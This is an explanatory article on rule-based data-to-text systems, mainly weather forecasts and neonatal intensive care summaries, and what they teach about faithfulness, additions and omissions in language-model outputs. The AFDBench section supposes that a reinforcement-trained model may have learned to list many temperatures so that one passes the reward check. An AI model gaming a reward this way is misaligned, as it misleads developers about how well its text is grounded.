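# What rule-based data-to-text systems teach about faithfulness in grounded AI

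## Turning data into text, and what it means to be faithful

Data-to-text generation means automatically writing prose from structured data such as tables, sensor readings or database records. It is a branch of natural language generation (NLG), the study of programs that write. Weather services, hospitals and newspapers have all used it, often because they wanted more text than their staff had time to write. In 2014, the company Arria built a forecast writer for the UK Met Office that was intended to cover 5,000 places. It turned a table of predicted temperatures, winds and rainfall for one place, such as Heathrow airport, into a short paragraph for the public.

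Arria's program was rule-based. Its developers wrote explicit rules for choosing the facts and the wording, which anyone with access could read. Trained neural networks, and then large language models, have since replaced rules in most research on the subject. The new systems are more fluent but much harder to inspect. Someone who asks a language model to summarize a set of records still has to decide which facts belong in the text and check the text against the data, just as the builders of the older programs did.

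### From speed readings to a sentence

The usual division of the work into stages comes from *An Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems* (Reiter, 2007). The textbook *Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, 2025) illustrates all five stages with DrivingFeedback, a simplified program that reports on unsafe driving. Its input is a car's speed each second, with the street name and the speed limit, which is 30 mph throughout. On King Street the readings are 30, 32, 35, 30, 33, 32, 27, 25, 30, 33, 33, 30, 25, 20, 15. The car then turns onto St Machar Drive and speeds up, reaching 32 mph for two seconds.

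**Signal analysis** finds patterns in the raw readings, here the stretches of driving above the limit. DrivingFeedback finds two on King Street and one on St Machar Drive. Taken literally, the readings show three on King Street, because the fourth reading drops to exactly 30 and splits the first stretch in two. GPS data are noisy, so the program treats that dip as an error and joins the two parts. This is sensible (a heart monitor reading that drops to zero when a baby kicks also needs correcting), but the count in the finished report depends on it. The patterns also have to make sense to a reader. A regression line through the acceleration on St Machar Drive fits the data best and gives "from 17 to 33 mph", but readers prefer "from 15 to 32", which are the actual first and last readings.

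**Data interpretation** turns the patterns into insights, which are facts at the level a reader cares about. DrivingFeedback merges the two King Street stretches into one cluster with two incidents and a top speed of 35. Rules at this stage can also grade an incident as very dangerous, identify one event as the cause of another, or score each insight for importance. Reiter reports that projects often spend more developer time on this stage than on anything else.

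**Document planning** takes the scored insights and decides what the text will state and in what order. This stage includes content selection, the choice of which facts to state out of all that the data support, and Gkatzia (2016), in *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems*, also places it here. DrivingFeedback does this with a script of a few lines, which keeps every insight whose importance exceeds a threshold, or the single most important one if none does, and sorts the result by time. The script keeps the King Street cluster and drops the St Machar Drive incident, so the report will not mention that incident even though the driver did speed there. Leaving it out is probably right for 2 mph over the limit, but it is still a judgment about what to report. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) remark in a footnote to *Natural Language Generation* that a system that selects content cannot give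 the whole truth.

**Microplanning** turns the plan into a specification for each sentence. It determines the wording ("twice" or "on two occasions"), how to refer to things ("King Street" is enough if the reader knows which city) and how many facts go into one sentence. Combining facts in a sentence can mislead even when every fact is right. Reiter gives the example of a sentence saying that a nurse gave a baby morphine and the baby vomited. A reader will tend to conclude that the morphine caused the vomiting.

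**Realisation** turns the specification into grammatical text, in this case "You sped twice on King Street." It handles tense, plurals, word order and punctuation. Free software libraries do most of this work.

Information flows one way through these stages, with no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* compared systems with very different theoretical bases and found that they had all ended up with this design. People may not write this way, but it makes errors easier to trace. If the report had read "three times", a developer could check each stage's output to find where the third incident appeared.

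### From stock reports to language models

The idea of separate stages is older than Reiter's version. In 1983, Kukich's *Knowledge-Based Report Generation* described a partly finished program for writing daily stock market reports from a database of half-hourly prices for over 1,200 stocks. Of its five modules, the first computed facts such as closing averages, the second inferred messages from them, the third put the messages in order of priority, and the last two turned them into prose. Kukich split the problem into what to say and how to say it, and saw that the first part was hard because there is no practical limit to the facts a program can compute. The program needed knowledge of the stock market to discard the trivial ones.

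FoG, short for Forecast Generator, brought the approach into daily use. Kittredge, Goldberg and colleagues (1994), in *Sublanguage Engineering in the FoG System*, report that it entered regular service with the Canadian weather service in 1991–92 and came to produce 40% of the country's operational marine forecasts, in English and French. Its builders had studied more than 100,000 words of old forecasts and found a few very common kinds of information and various rare ones, such as stronger winds in Arctic fjords. They left out the kinds that called for deep meteorological reasoning, because programming that reasoning would have cost too much. They later came under pressure to put some of them back, since an unexpectedly high wind in a fjord matters a great deal to a ship. The corpus had at least alerted the builders to the rare cases, so they left them out on purpose.

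FoG fell out of use in 1995. In Arria's *FoG*, a short reminiscence, Reiter says this was largely because the weather service could not modify the program and had to ask the company that built it for every change. Later rule-based systems included SumTime-Mousam, which wrote weather forecasts, and BT-45, which summarised the records of newborn babies in intensive care.

Around 2015 researchers began to use deep neural networks for the task, and by 2020 these dominated the academic conferences. Many of the new systems were end-to-end, meaning that a single network learned to turn data directly into text from example pairs. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, attention moved to general-purpose language models that need only a written request. These approaches are attractive because a rule-based system with wide coverage may need thousands of rules, all written by hand. Reiter points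 out that the old decisions remain. Turning weather data into a forecast still involves choosing patterns, insights, order and wording, but those choices are now made inside the network, where nobody can read them directly. Van Miltenburg and Lin write that rule-based text tends to be correct but a bit stiff, while neural text tends to be fluent but is sometimes wrong.

### Language models that write from given material

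The knowledge a language model absorbs in training is called parametric knowledge. It stops at the date of training and does not include a company's private files. A grounded system therefore gives the model outside material at the time of writing, and the model is meant to base its text on that material.

One common form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. Before any question comes in, software cuts the documents into chunks and builds a searchable index of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends indexing each chunk in two ways, one for exact terms such as numbers and product codes and one for similarity of meaning. When a question comes in, the system may reword it, then searches the index, filters the results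 and gives the remaining passages to the model, which answers from them, ideally with a citation for each claim. The designer fixes this sequence in advance in plain RAG, while in agentic RAG the model controls whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. In both versions, the search makes some of the choices that document planning used to make.

A tool-backed system gets its material by running software. The model can only produce text, so *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that it writes a call with suitable parameters, the surrounding system executes the call, and the result can go into a further prompt from which the model writes its reply. Asked about tomorrow's wind, a model might send a place and a date to a forecast service, get a table back, and put the table into words, which is data-to-text generation again.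 Many such connections now follow the Model Context Protocol, a shared format that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and donated to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) points out that the protocol covers how a model describes and makes a call, but not who has the authority to execute it or how to validate its contents.

### Faithful is not the same as true

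A text is faithful if the data or documents behind it support every statement in it, whether or not those statements are true. For example, if a broken thermometer records 40C in January, a report of 40C is faithful to the data but false.

The opposite case, true but unfaithful, turns up in Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They had people check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles, written by four neural systems and by journalists. One of their illustrations concerns an article about the race for London mayor that never mentions the year. A language model's summary put the election in 2016, which was correct. The year must have come from parametric knowledge, because the article did not contain it. (The same summary got the candidate's name wrong.)

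Opinions differ on whether such a detail counts as a fault. Maynez and colleagues accepted material from outside the document if it was true, because good human summaries also draw on background knowledge. But over 90% of the outside material added by the systems they studied was erroneous, which makes accepting it look risky, at least for the models of 2020. That figure is probably out of date, since newer models know more. It is still harder to check whether an outside detail is true than whether a text is faithful, because the reader has to look beyond the source.

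The choice of standard also changes what counts as an error. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define both standards for answers to quiz-style questions. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the factual standard, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails only under the faithfulness standard. People labelled 900 answers by the factual standard, and language models then judged the same answers under different instructions. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more with the human labels when instructed to assess factual correctness rather than faithfulness. Valjakka and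 colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG and summarisation.

An addition is a statement in the text that the source contradicts or does not support. Much of the literature calls it a hallucination. For data-to-text work, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates contradicted additions from unsupported ones. A win–loss record of 18–4 is a contradiction if the data list five losses, while an unsupported addition brings in something the data do not cover. An omission is a fact in the source that the reader needed but the text leaves out. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, also counts omissions as hallucinations, but separating additions from omissions is more useful because finding them takes different information.

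### Two rates and a backup log

Each fault has a simple measure:

addition rate = unsupported statements / all statements in the text

omission rate = required facts not stated / all required facts

The required facts, or required content, are the facts a text should state for a given reader and purpose. Coverage is the share of these facts that the text states, which equals one minus the omission rate.

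Suppose a backup log records that the job ran at 02:00, copied 412 files in 14 minutes, failed on 3 files and left the disk 96% full. A program turns this into the sentence "The backup ran at 02:00 and copied 412 files in 14 minutes." The log supports all three statements in the sentence (the start time, the number of files and the duration), so the addition rate is 0/3. But the administrator who reads the message each morning needs to know that the backup ran, that some files failed and that the disk is nearly full. The text gives only the first of these facts, so the omission rate is 2/3, and the administrator will probably think that all is well.

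Computing the addition rate required only the log, the text and a minor decision about how to split the sentence into statements. Computing the omission rate also required a list of what this reader needs, which the log does not contain. For a colleague who only wants to know when the job runs, how long it takes and how much it copies, the same sentence has an omission rate of zero.

A checker that looks only for additions will therefore favour cautious systems that state little. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured this effect on Formula 1 timing data, from which software can derive a full list of relevant facts for each decision. For a driver's tyre strategy, the list includes the number of stops, their laps, the tyre changes and the finishing position. Several language models explained these decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In Portuguese, grok-4.3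 made the fewest unsupported claims, with an addition rate of 11%, but covered only 46% of the relevant facts. Claude-sonnet-4-6 had a higher addition rate, about 18%, but covered 84%. On a score that combines the two measures, grok-4.3 fell from first place to last. In English, however, grok-4.3 covered 84% of the relevant facts and had the best combined score of the general-purpose models.

Santillana calls the list of facts complete, and relative to the timing data it more or less is. But someone first had to decide that a good explanation should cover pit laps and tyre changes. In a rule-based generator, the equivalent decision is in the document planner, where a developer can read it and object to it. Someone who pastes a backup log into a chat window and asks for a summary may never have written down what the summary should cover.

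## Weather forecasts: deciding which changes to report

Researchers at the University of Aberdeen built SumTime-Mousam in the early 2000s to write marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs in the North Sea. Oil company staff used the forecasts to decide such things as when to unload a supply boat or send divers down. The researchers had to write down how the program would decide which weather changes to report. For wind, the decision depended largely on one number, which set how far the text could differ from the data before the program had to mention another change.

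Sripada, Reiter and colleagues (2004), in *Lessons from Deploying NLG Technology for Marine Weather Forecast Text Generation*, report that Weathernews (UK) Ltd had used the program for a year to produce 150 draft forecasts a day. A forecaster first loaded the output of a numerical weather model and corrected any figures that looked wrong given satellite maps or experience. The program then wrote a draft of about 400 words. While reading the draft, the forecaster often noticed something else to correct in the data, so they might repeat these steps several times before editing the final text and sending it to the customer. The developers had not expected people to use the drafts to understand the data.

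### Fitting lines to the wind

The weather model gives a wind speed and direction every three hours. Reporting all of these figures in prose would be tedious to read, so the program picks a few by segmentation, which means approximating the figures with as few straight lines as possible. If a line fits a stretch of figures well, the text can give just the figures at its two ends. A reader who knows that the wind will ease from 12 knots to 8 by mid afternoon can estimate the speeds in between.

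The program works from the bottom up, starting with a separate line between each pair of neighbouring readings. It then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring lines whose merger adds the least error, and stops when the next merger would push the error over a threshold. Weathernews could change this threshold in a control file. A higher threshold gives fewer lines and a shorter text.

The developers published the wind data for 14 July 2003 as an example. The direction was east-southeast (ESE) all day, so there was no change to report. The speeds, given every three hours from midnight to midnight, were 12, 12, 11, 11, 10, 8, 9, 11 and 13 knots. A single straight line from the first reading to the last gives about 12.6 knots at 15:00, when the reading is 8, an error of about 4.6 knots. Two lines that meet at the 15:00 reading reduce the largest error to 1.4 knots, at 09:00, where the line gives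 9.6 and the reading is 11. A third line, with another joint at 09:00, would reduce the largest error to about 0.7 knots.

If error is measured as the largest miss, a threshold of 5 knots would leave the dip out of the forecast. A threshold of 2 knots would include it, and a threshold of 1 knot would also report that the wind hardly changed until 09:00. Every figure in all three texts would come from the data, so checking the figures one by one would not show which text to prefer.

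The program used two lines to select the readings 12, 8 and 13. Its draft began "ESE 10-15 gradually easing 10 or less by mid afternoon" and then had the wind increasing to 11-16 by midnight. The forecaster changed this to "ESE 10-15 decreasing 10 or less for a time later". The wind was between 10 and 15 knots all day except at 15:00 and 18:00, and the forecaster treated those two readings as a brief exception to a steady wind. The forecaster left out the final rise to 13 knots because 13 is within that range. The edit also removed the exact time of the dip, which matters to someone planning a job for a calm hour.

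### Size is a poor guide to relevance

Standard segmentation comes from data mining, where people don't have to read the result. The Aberdeen group changed it after working with forecasters and users, and described all of the changes as applications of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for how a cooperative speaker helps a listener: say what is true (quality), say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), be relevant, and be clear (manner). Running each line between two actual readings, instead of using a regression line like the one for St Machar Drive, fits the maxim of quality, and the threshold fits the maxim of quantity.

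Relevance is harder, because a small change sometimes matters more than a large one. *Acquiring and Using Limited User Models in NLG* (Reiter, Sripada and Williams, 2003) describes how an expert meteorologist set the program's parameters for each customer after talking to them about their work. In winds below 15 knots, a shift from north to north-northeast makes no difference to most work on a rig, but it matters when the crew is flaring (burning off) gas. The program had no data on the crew's plans for the day, so the expert had to choose between never reporting such shifts, which made the forecast slightly better on most days, and always reporting them, which made it much better on a few. The developers did not seriously pursue having crews enter their plans, because installing the software and training people to use it would have cost too much.

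In this case the setting stayed the same while the required content varied from day to day, so no setting was right for every day. The rule did have the advantage of being explicit, and the expert could change it, but this advantage shrank over time. Reiter and colleagues admit that later versions used more sophisticated algorithms, which a meteorologist found harder to understand and adjust.

Getting a rule from an expert was also difficult. A forecaster who thought aloud while writing seemed to report the next reading that differed from the first by at least five knots. *Exploiting a parallel TEXT*, by Sripada, Reiter and colleagues, illustrates this with an invented day on which the wind rises steadily from 5 knots to 13. The forecaster's rule selects the reading of 10 knots at 15:00, so the forecast describes a rise by mid afternoon. Segmentation fits one line to the whole day and reports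 the rise to 13 by midnight. When the developers evaluated both methods, segmentation did better, and the forecaster eventually agreed. The developers concluded that he had not described his own procedure accurately. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003) found that the main problem with every technique they tried for acquiring knowledge, in this project and an earlier one on letters to smokers, was the quality of that knowledge.

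Forecasters used a more involved process than either method. In *A Two-stage Model for Content Determination*, Sripada, Reiter and colleagues describe a forecaster who first formed an overall picture of fronts and air masses, and only then decided what to tell the customer. Segmentation can measure only the size of a shift, but the forecaster used this picture to judge whether a brief shift was plausible. For example, the forecaster would leave out a single northeasterly reading in a day of northerly wind if it looked like an artefact of the simulation.

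On another occasion the data gave a wind speed of 19 knots and the forecaster wrote "20-24". Rig staff follow different procedures above 20 knots, for example when docking supply boats, and the forecaster wanted them to be ready because a wind that averages 19 knots will often go above 20 for a minute or so. Under a strict faithfulness standard, "20-24" is an addition, since the table contradicts it, but it is probably the most useful part of the sentence. A checker with access only to the table would mark it as an error, because accepting it requires information about docking procedures.

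Sripada and colleagues also compared the content a prototype selected with the content of forecasts that people had written from the same data. The two matched well in about 85% of cases, which were days of routine weather. Most of the other 15% were days with more complex weather, when a rig presumably most needs a good forecast.

### What the forecasters changed

Weathernews staff already corrected every draft, so the developers could study the corrections without paying anyone to make them. They collected 2,728 forecasts from June to August 2003, about a million words, and reran the program on the final data to recover the drafts. They then used software to split the texts into 73,041 phrases, each about the weather at one point in time, and to match each draft phrase with one in the corrected version where possible.

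The forecasters had left 60% of the phrases unchanged and edited 30%. The software could not align the other 10%. The developers checked some of the unaligned phrases by hand and found that the forecaster had usually disagreed with the program about content, because the forecaster had analysed the data more carefully and judged better which changes the customer would care about.

Edits are hard to count because a count treats a main decision, the further edits it forces and matters of taste alike. In one example, the draft had a southwesterly wind of 20-25 knots, "backing SSW 28-33 by midday" (backing means shifting anticlockwise), and then gradually increasing to 34-39 by midnight. The forecaster changed this to "SW 22-27 gradually increasing SSW 34-39". The main decision was to drop the midday phrase, perhaps to make the rise through the day stand out. The forecaster then had to delete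 the word "then" and move "SSW" to the end. Deleting "by midnight" was a matter of taste, since some forecasters include the last time in such a sentence and others don't.

In the phrases that aligned, the developers counted 54,919 edits. About 65% were ellipsis edits, in which the forecaster added or deleted words, 20% replaced a figure or a direction, and 15% replaced some other word. Of the ellipsis edits, 70% were deletions. The drafts seem to have included unneeded words more often than they omitted needed ones, although many deletions only tidied up after another change. Extra words are the better error when an editor will see the text, because deleting a word is quicker than thinking of a missing one and typing it. The developers recommended leaving words out only when the case was clear. Even a replaced figure may not indicate a fault in the text generator, because some forecasters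 who distrusted the weather model corrected the text instead of the data.

Individual forecasters edited between 4% and 93% of phrases, so an edit rate depends a great deal on who is editing. The forecaster who edited 93% was among the most experienced and took pride in well-crafted forecasts. The developers had assumed that people would change only what was wrong, but came to think that the real corrections were mixed in with preferences and knock-on changes. They could have separated these by asking the forecasters for their reasons. The edits were more useful as a measure of effort. Counting a deletion as 1 and an addition or replacement as 5, correcting the drafts came to about 15% of the effort of writing the forecasts from scratch.

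One strength of the arrangement at Weathernews was that the person reading the draft had already studied the data and knew the customer. That person could notice when something was missing, which a customer with only the finished forecast could not have done.

### When "by evening" means midnight

Even when two forecasters chose the same fact, they might put it in words that meant different things. In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases from a Parallel Text-Data Corpus*, Reiter and Sripada inferred what five forecasters meant by their time phrases from forecasts people had written before the program was installed and the data behind those forecasts. If a forecast said that the wind would be southwesterly at 10-14 knots by evening, they searched the data for a row with that direction and a speed in that range. If only the 18:00 row matched, they took "by evening" to mean 18:00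 in that forecast. If several rows matched, they picked the one with the speed closest to the middle of the range, or discarded the phrase if that did not settle it.

This gave 2,539 usable pairs of phrases and data rows. The researchers tested the method on phrases with an obvious meaning, such as "by midnight", and it found the right time in 86% of cases. The forecasters largely agreed about "by midday" but not about "by evening", which one used for 18:00 in 30 of 37 cases and another used for midnight in 80 of 91. An error rate of 14% is far too small to explain that difference. Customers received forecasts from all five forecasters, so the meaning of the same phrase could differ by six hours depending on who was on duty.

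Forecasters also chose different verbs. When the wind dropped and its direction became variable, one forecaster always wrote "easing", another always "decreasing", and two others usually "falling". The date of the forecast helped predict the choice for at least one of them, which suggests that his habits had changed over time. Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, found similar disagreement outside meteorology. They described five people with different levels of programming skill to 21 academics and postgraduates and asked which of the five "knows Java". Everyone agreed about the most and least skilled, but 13 of the 21 accepted someone who could write programs only within a single class.

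A program can at least use a phrase in the same way every time. The developers compared common usage with an expert's suggestions and settled on one phrase for each time of day, as Sripada and colleagues report:

| Hour | Most common in forecasts | Expert's suggestion | SumTime-Mousam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | by late evening | around midnight | by midnight |
| 03:00 | tonight | in early hours | after midnight |
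| 06:00 | overnight | in early morning | by early morning |
| 09:00 | by midday | during midday | by morning |
| 12:00 | by midday | around midday | by midday |
| 15:00 | by mid afternoon | in mid afternoon | by mid afternoon |
| 18:00 | by evening | in early evening | by early evening |
| 21:00 | by evening | during night | by evening |

Copying the most common phrase for each hour would have been simpler, but it would have given 09:00 and 12:00 the same phrase, and likewise 18:00 and 21:00. A system trained to imitate these forecasts would tend to pick up that ambiguity. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) describes a general policy of avoiding words that only a few people used or that people interpreted differently. However, the table still includes "by evening", with a fixed meaning of 21:00. A reader who took it to mean 18:00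 or midnight would be three hours off at first, but could learn the program's meaning because it never changed.

The same policy made the program look worse in the study of edits. The program always used "easing" for a drop in wind speed, and three forecasters usually changed this to "decreasing". Each change counted as an edit, although accepting these changes would have brought back the variation that the developers wanted to remove.

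### Asking the readers

The developers also asked people who regularly used marine forecasts which texts they preferred. Reiter describes the design in *NLG Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides. The team chose five sets of weather data, one for each of the five forecasters. To avoid picking favourable examples, they took the first text that each forecaster had written after a fixed date. Each set of data had three versions of the text: the forecaster's own, SumTime-Mousam's, and a hybrid in which the program's rules put the forecaster's choice of content into words. The 73 readers saw two of the three versions and chose which was easier to read, more accurate and more appropriate. They could also answer that the two were the same.

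| Comparison and question | Preferred computer or hybrid | Preferred human | Same | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime-Mousam: more appropriate | 43% | 27% | 30% | 0.021 |
| SumTime-Mousam: more accurate | 51% | 33% | 15% | 0.011 |
| SumTime-Mousam: easier to read | 41% | 36% | 23% | over 0.1 |
| Hybrid: more appropriate | 38% | 28% | 34% | over 0.1 |
| Hybrid: more accurate | 45% | 36% | 19% | over 0.1 |
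| Hybrid: easier to read | 51% | 17% | 33% | under 0.0001 |

The team hypothesized in advance that readers would find the program's texts more appropriate than the human ones, and that they would find the hybrids easier to read. Because there were two hypotheses, each needed a p-value below 0.025, and both met that threshold. Reiter does not count the accuracy result as significant, despite its lower p-value, because nobody had predicted it.

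The hybrid texts contained the same facts as the human texts, so their large lead in readability must have come from the wording. The program's own texts used the same wording rules but were only slightly more readable than the human texts. A likely explanation is that the program's choice of content made its texts harder to read, which would fit with how often the Weathernews forecasters deleted content. This is still a guess, because the experiment did not compare the program's texts directly with the hybrids. In early results from a separate comprehension test, readers made fewer mistakes when computer wording expressed content that a person had selected, which is also consistent with this explanation.

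Reiter and colleagues thought this might be the first evaluation to show computer-generated texts beating human ones. It was good evidence for the data-to-word rules but weaker evidence about content selection, because the five days may not have included difficult weather, and readers comparing two texts may not notice a fact missing from both.

The result also makes human texts an awkward standard. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, Reiter and Belz checked whether automatic scores of similarity to a human text agreed with people's judgments of computer-generated forecasts. According to Reiter's slides, one such score predicted how clear people found a forecast, but none predicted how accurate they found it. A similarity score penalizes a program for writing "by midnight" where the forecaster wrote "by late evening", even though studies with readers suggested that "by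 midnight" was less ambiguous.

### Language models and forecast discussions

Two projects from 2026 gave language models a related but harder task. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service write Area Forecast Discussions, which explain the reasoning behind a forecast and often extend a week ahead. For *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) collected 7,732 discussions that 13 offices wrote between January and April 2026. They paired each one with data from WeatherNext 2, Google's AI weather model, and asked language models to write the discussion from the data.

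Two of their scores bear on content. Met-Align takes all the two- and three-digit numbers in the forecaster's discussion and measures what share of them also appear in the model's. Input-Grounding is the average of three checks against the data:

- whether any number in the text is within 3°F of the input temperature, with half marks for within 10°F;
- whether the correct wind direction appears;
- whether the text correctly identifies high or low pressure.

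Three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored about 0.88 on Input-Grounding but only about 13% on Met-Align. Neither score is strong evidence that the models were mostly faithful but chose the wrong facts.

Input-Grounding gives a text credit for including a few correct details and deducts nothing for anything else it adds. A discussion with one correct temperature, the right wind direction, the right pressure and a dozen invented figures would get full marks. A score of 0.88 therefore does not mean that 12% of the statements were unsupported. The paper equates a Met-Align score of 0% with complete numerical hallucination, but a text could also score zero by reporting other, correct numbers.

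SumTime-Mousam's draft in the 14 July example scores 100% on Met-Align because it contains both numbers in the forecaster's sentence, 10 and 15, even though the forecaster rejected the draft's account of the day. In the southwesterly example, the forecaster's numbers are 22, 27, 34 and 39. The draft contains only the last two and scores 50%, largely because the forecaster moved one range up by two knots.

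Singh and colleagues then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages. They first trained it to imitate the forecasters' discussions, which left all the scores unchanged. They suspect the cause was too little training or a technical fault, such as a mismatch in numerical precision between training and testing. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote four versions of each discussion, and software rewarded versions for a temperature close to the input, for the correct wind and pressure, and for the Weather Service's format and vocabulary. On 1,033 discussions from two offices left out of the training, Input-Grounding rose from 0.881 to 0.940 and the score for professional vocabulary from 0.318 to 0.619. Met-Align stayed at about 14%.

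The gain in grounding is hard to interpret because the rewards were very similar to the checks in the score. The reward for temperature was at its maximum from the first step of training. Singh and colleagues raise the possibility that the model had learned to mention a wide range of temperatures so that one would be close enough. They think the high score on the two unseen offices is evidence against this, but the evidence is weak, because a model that had learned to do this would also do it when writing about Boston. The clearest improvement was in format and vocabulary, which may make readers less likely to doubt a text even when the data doesn't support it any better.

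The paper's example shows what these checks miss. Given a temperature of 68.2°F for Louisville, Kentucky, along with other data, the model correctly wrote "mid to upper 60s". Its written reasoning also mentioned an area of low pressure in the Ozarks, hundreds of miles away, and its discussion described a weak boundary with little moisture across the area. The forecaster had also described such a boundary, and the paper treats the match as a success. But the input covered conditions at only one location, which is not enough to place a low in the Ozarks. Louisville was not one of the two offices left out of the training, so the model may have picked up the detail from the forecaster's own text. Judged by faithfulness to the input, the detail is an addition, and training a model to imitate discussions like this one rewards it for such additions.

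### Poor selection, or missing data?

Singh and colleagues attribute the low Met-Align score to the input. Each discussion covers several days and may contain dozens of figures, such as tonight's low and the highs for the rest of the week, but the model received a forecast for only one six-hour period. Even if it reported that data perfectly, its text would lack most of those figures. The limited input is probably the main cause, but the fact that training made no difference is little evidence for this, because the second stage never rewarded the model for choosing the numbers a forecaster would choose, and the first stage seems not to have worked.

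*SynopticBench*, by Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026), helps separate the two explanations. It pairs 1,367,041 discussions from 2016 to 2025 with maps from the US government's main global weather model. Forecasters often consult other weather models, so Higgins and colleagues deleted the sentences that named one. They also cut forecasts for more than two days ahead and kept only sentences about large-scale features such as ridges (high pressure) and troughs (low pressure). The remaining text should be closer to what a reader could know from the maps.

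Their score looks at which pressure systems each text mentions, and where. The coverage ratio is the share of these mentions, in both texts together, that have a counterpart in a related place in the other text. It falls whether the model invents a system or leaves one out, so it does not separate additions from omissions. The match score measures whether the paired mentions have a similar balance of highs and lows, and random guessing would give about 0.5. Multiplying the two gives the overall score. For discussions of a single location, the results included:

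| Source of the text | Match score | Coverage ratio | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the task | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Random old discussion, same place and month | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-11B without the map | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro, which was given the map, did no better than a discussion from another day. Training helped Qwen a good deal, but its coverage was still only slightly above that of a model without the map. Much of the coverage seems to come from patterns in which features people usually mention in a given place. The trained model did use the map to tell highs from lows, as its match score shows. When Higgins and colleagues pooled all the locations for each forecast, no model beat the discussions from other days.

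So poor selection is a more plausible explanation here than in *AFDBench*, but missing data could still be the cause. A forecaster may rely on another weather model without naming it, and each map showed an average over two days, which blurs anything that moves. Each score also covers only one kind of feature. In one case the model predicted an inch of snow, which the map could not have shown, but its score for pressure systems was unaffected.

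The marine forecasts give a rough idea of how often people depart from data they do have. Reiter and Sripada tried to match 3,654 wind phrases to the table the forecaster had used, and 343 of them, about 9%, matched no row. They attribute this to forecasters adjusting the figures using satellite images and experience, merging two changes from different times, and making plain mistakes. A program working from the table alone could not reproduce those phrases, and it should not try to reproduce the mistakes.

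A fairer test of selection would count a fact from the forecaster's text as an omission only if the model left it out and could have worked it out from its input. The test would also need a human comparison. *AFDBench* lists the human expert at 100% only because it compares each forecaster's discussion with itself. A second forecaster with the same data would score lower, perhaps much lower given how the staff at Weathernews differed, but neither project measured this.

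## Intensive care summaries: correct statements, missing facts

Researchers in Aberdeen and Edinburgh tested whether a data-to-text program helped its readers make better decisions, which none of the weather forecast studies did. The program, BT-45, summarised about 45 minutes of data on a newborn baby in intensive care to help doctors and nurses decide what to do next. Most of what it wrote was correct. It did worst where its rules left out something the reader needed. In one group of cases, the rules left out that information because the program had analysed the data correctly.

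### Text or graphs?

Sensors on a baby in neonatal intensive care measure heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood. A monitor graphs each measurement over time. The graphs contain many artefacts, which are readings caused by measurement faults, such as a probe slipping or falling off. Experienced staff learn to recognise artefacts quickly, but junior staff may find it hard. Earlier research had found that putting such graphs on a ward did not necessarily improve care.

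Law, Freer and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, tested whether written summaries would help staff more than graphs. They recruited 40 staff, eight from each of five groups that ranged from junior nurses to senior doctors, and presented half of the scenarios as graphs and half as text. Two experts had written the texts, which described the readings and any treatment but did not interpret them medically. For each scenario, the staff picked the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18, including doing nothing. They picked more of the appropriate actions after reading text, and the format did not affect how fast they responded.

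However, some of these texts had taken several hours to write, which was more time than any ward could spare. The BabyTalk project set out to have a computer write them, and BT-45 was its first system.

### How BT-45 chose its facts

BT-45's input was once-a-second readings from seven channels, along with events that staff had logged, such as drug doses and equipment changes. In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues illustrate the program with one baby's data from 13:30 to 14:10. They deliberately chose a case in which BT-45's text was relatively poor.

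The first stage found patterns in the readings, such as spikes, and the second interpreted them. In the example log, staff tried to insert a line (a thin tube) into a vein at 13:53, 13:58 and 14:08, and removed it each time. Rules combined these six entries into one event, a failed attempt to insert a line. The rules drew on BT-45's ontology, an organised list of about 550 concepts and the relations between them. It recorded, for example, that giving a drug is a kind of intervention. Other rules linked events as cause and effect, and scored each event for medical importance.

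The document planner then selected events, mainly by their importance and their links to each other. In the example, it left out most of the spikes in oxygen and carbon dioxide. The last stage put the selected events into words.

The developers kept interpretation to a minimum, and the program made no diagnoses, but it did make some inferences. For example, it wrote that the baby's oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use) dropped to 65% at 13:50 and that staff set the oxygen supply to 50% "as a result". The log records when staff changed the oxygen supply but not why, so the phrase "as a result" came from a rule about what usually causes what.

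### Scoring the decisions

*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) reports the main experiment in full. The participants were 35 doctors and nurses from the neonatal unit at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. The 24 scenarios came from the records of real babies. In 21 of them, ward staff had gone on to take one of seven actions, such as adjusting the ventilation, with three scenarios for each action. In the other three, staff had not needed to act.

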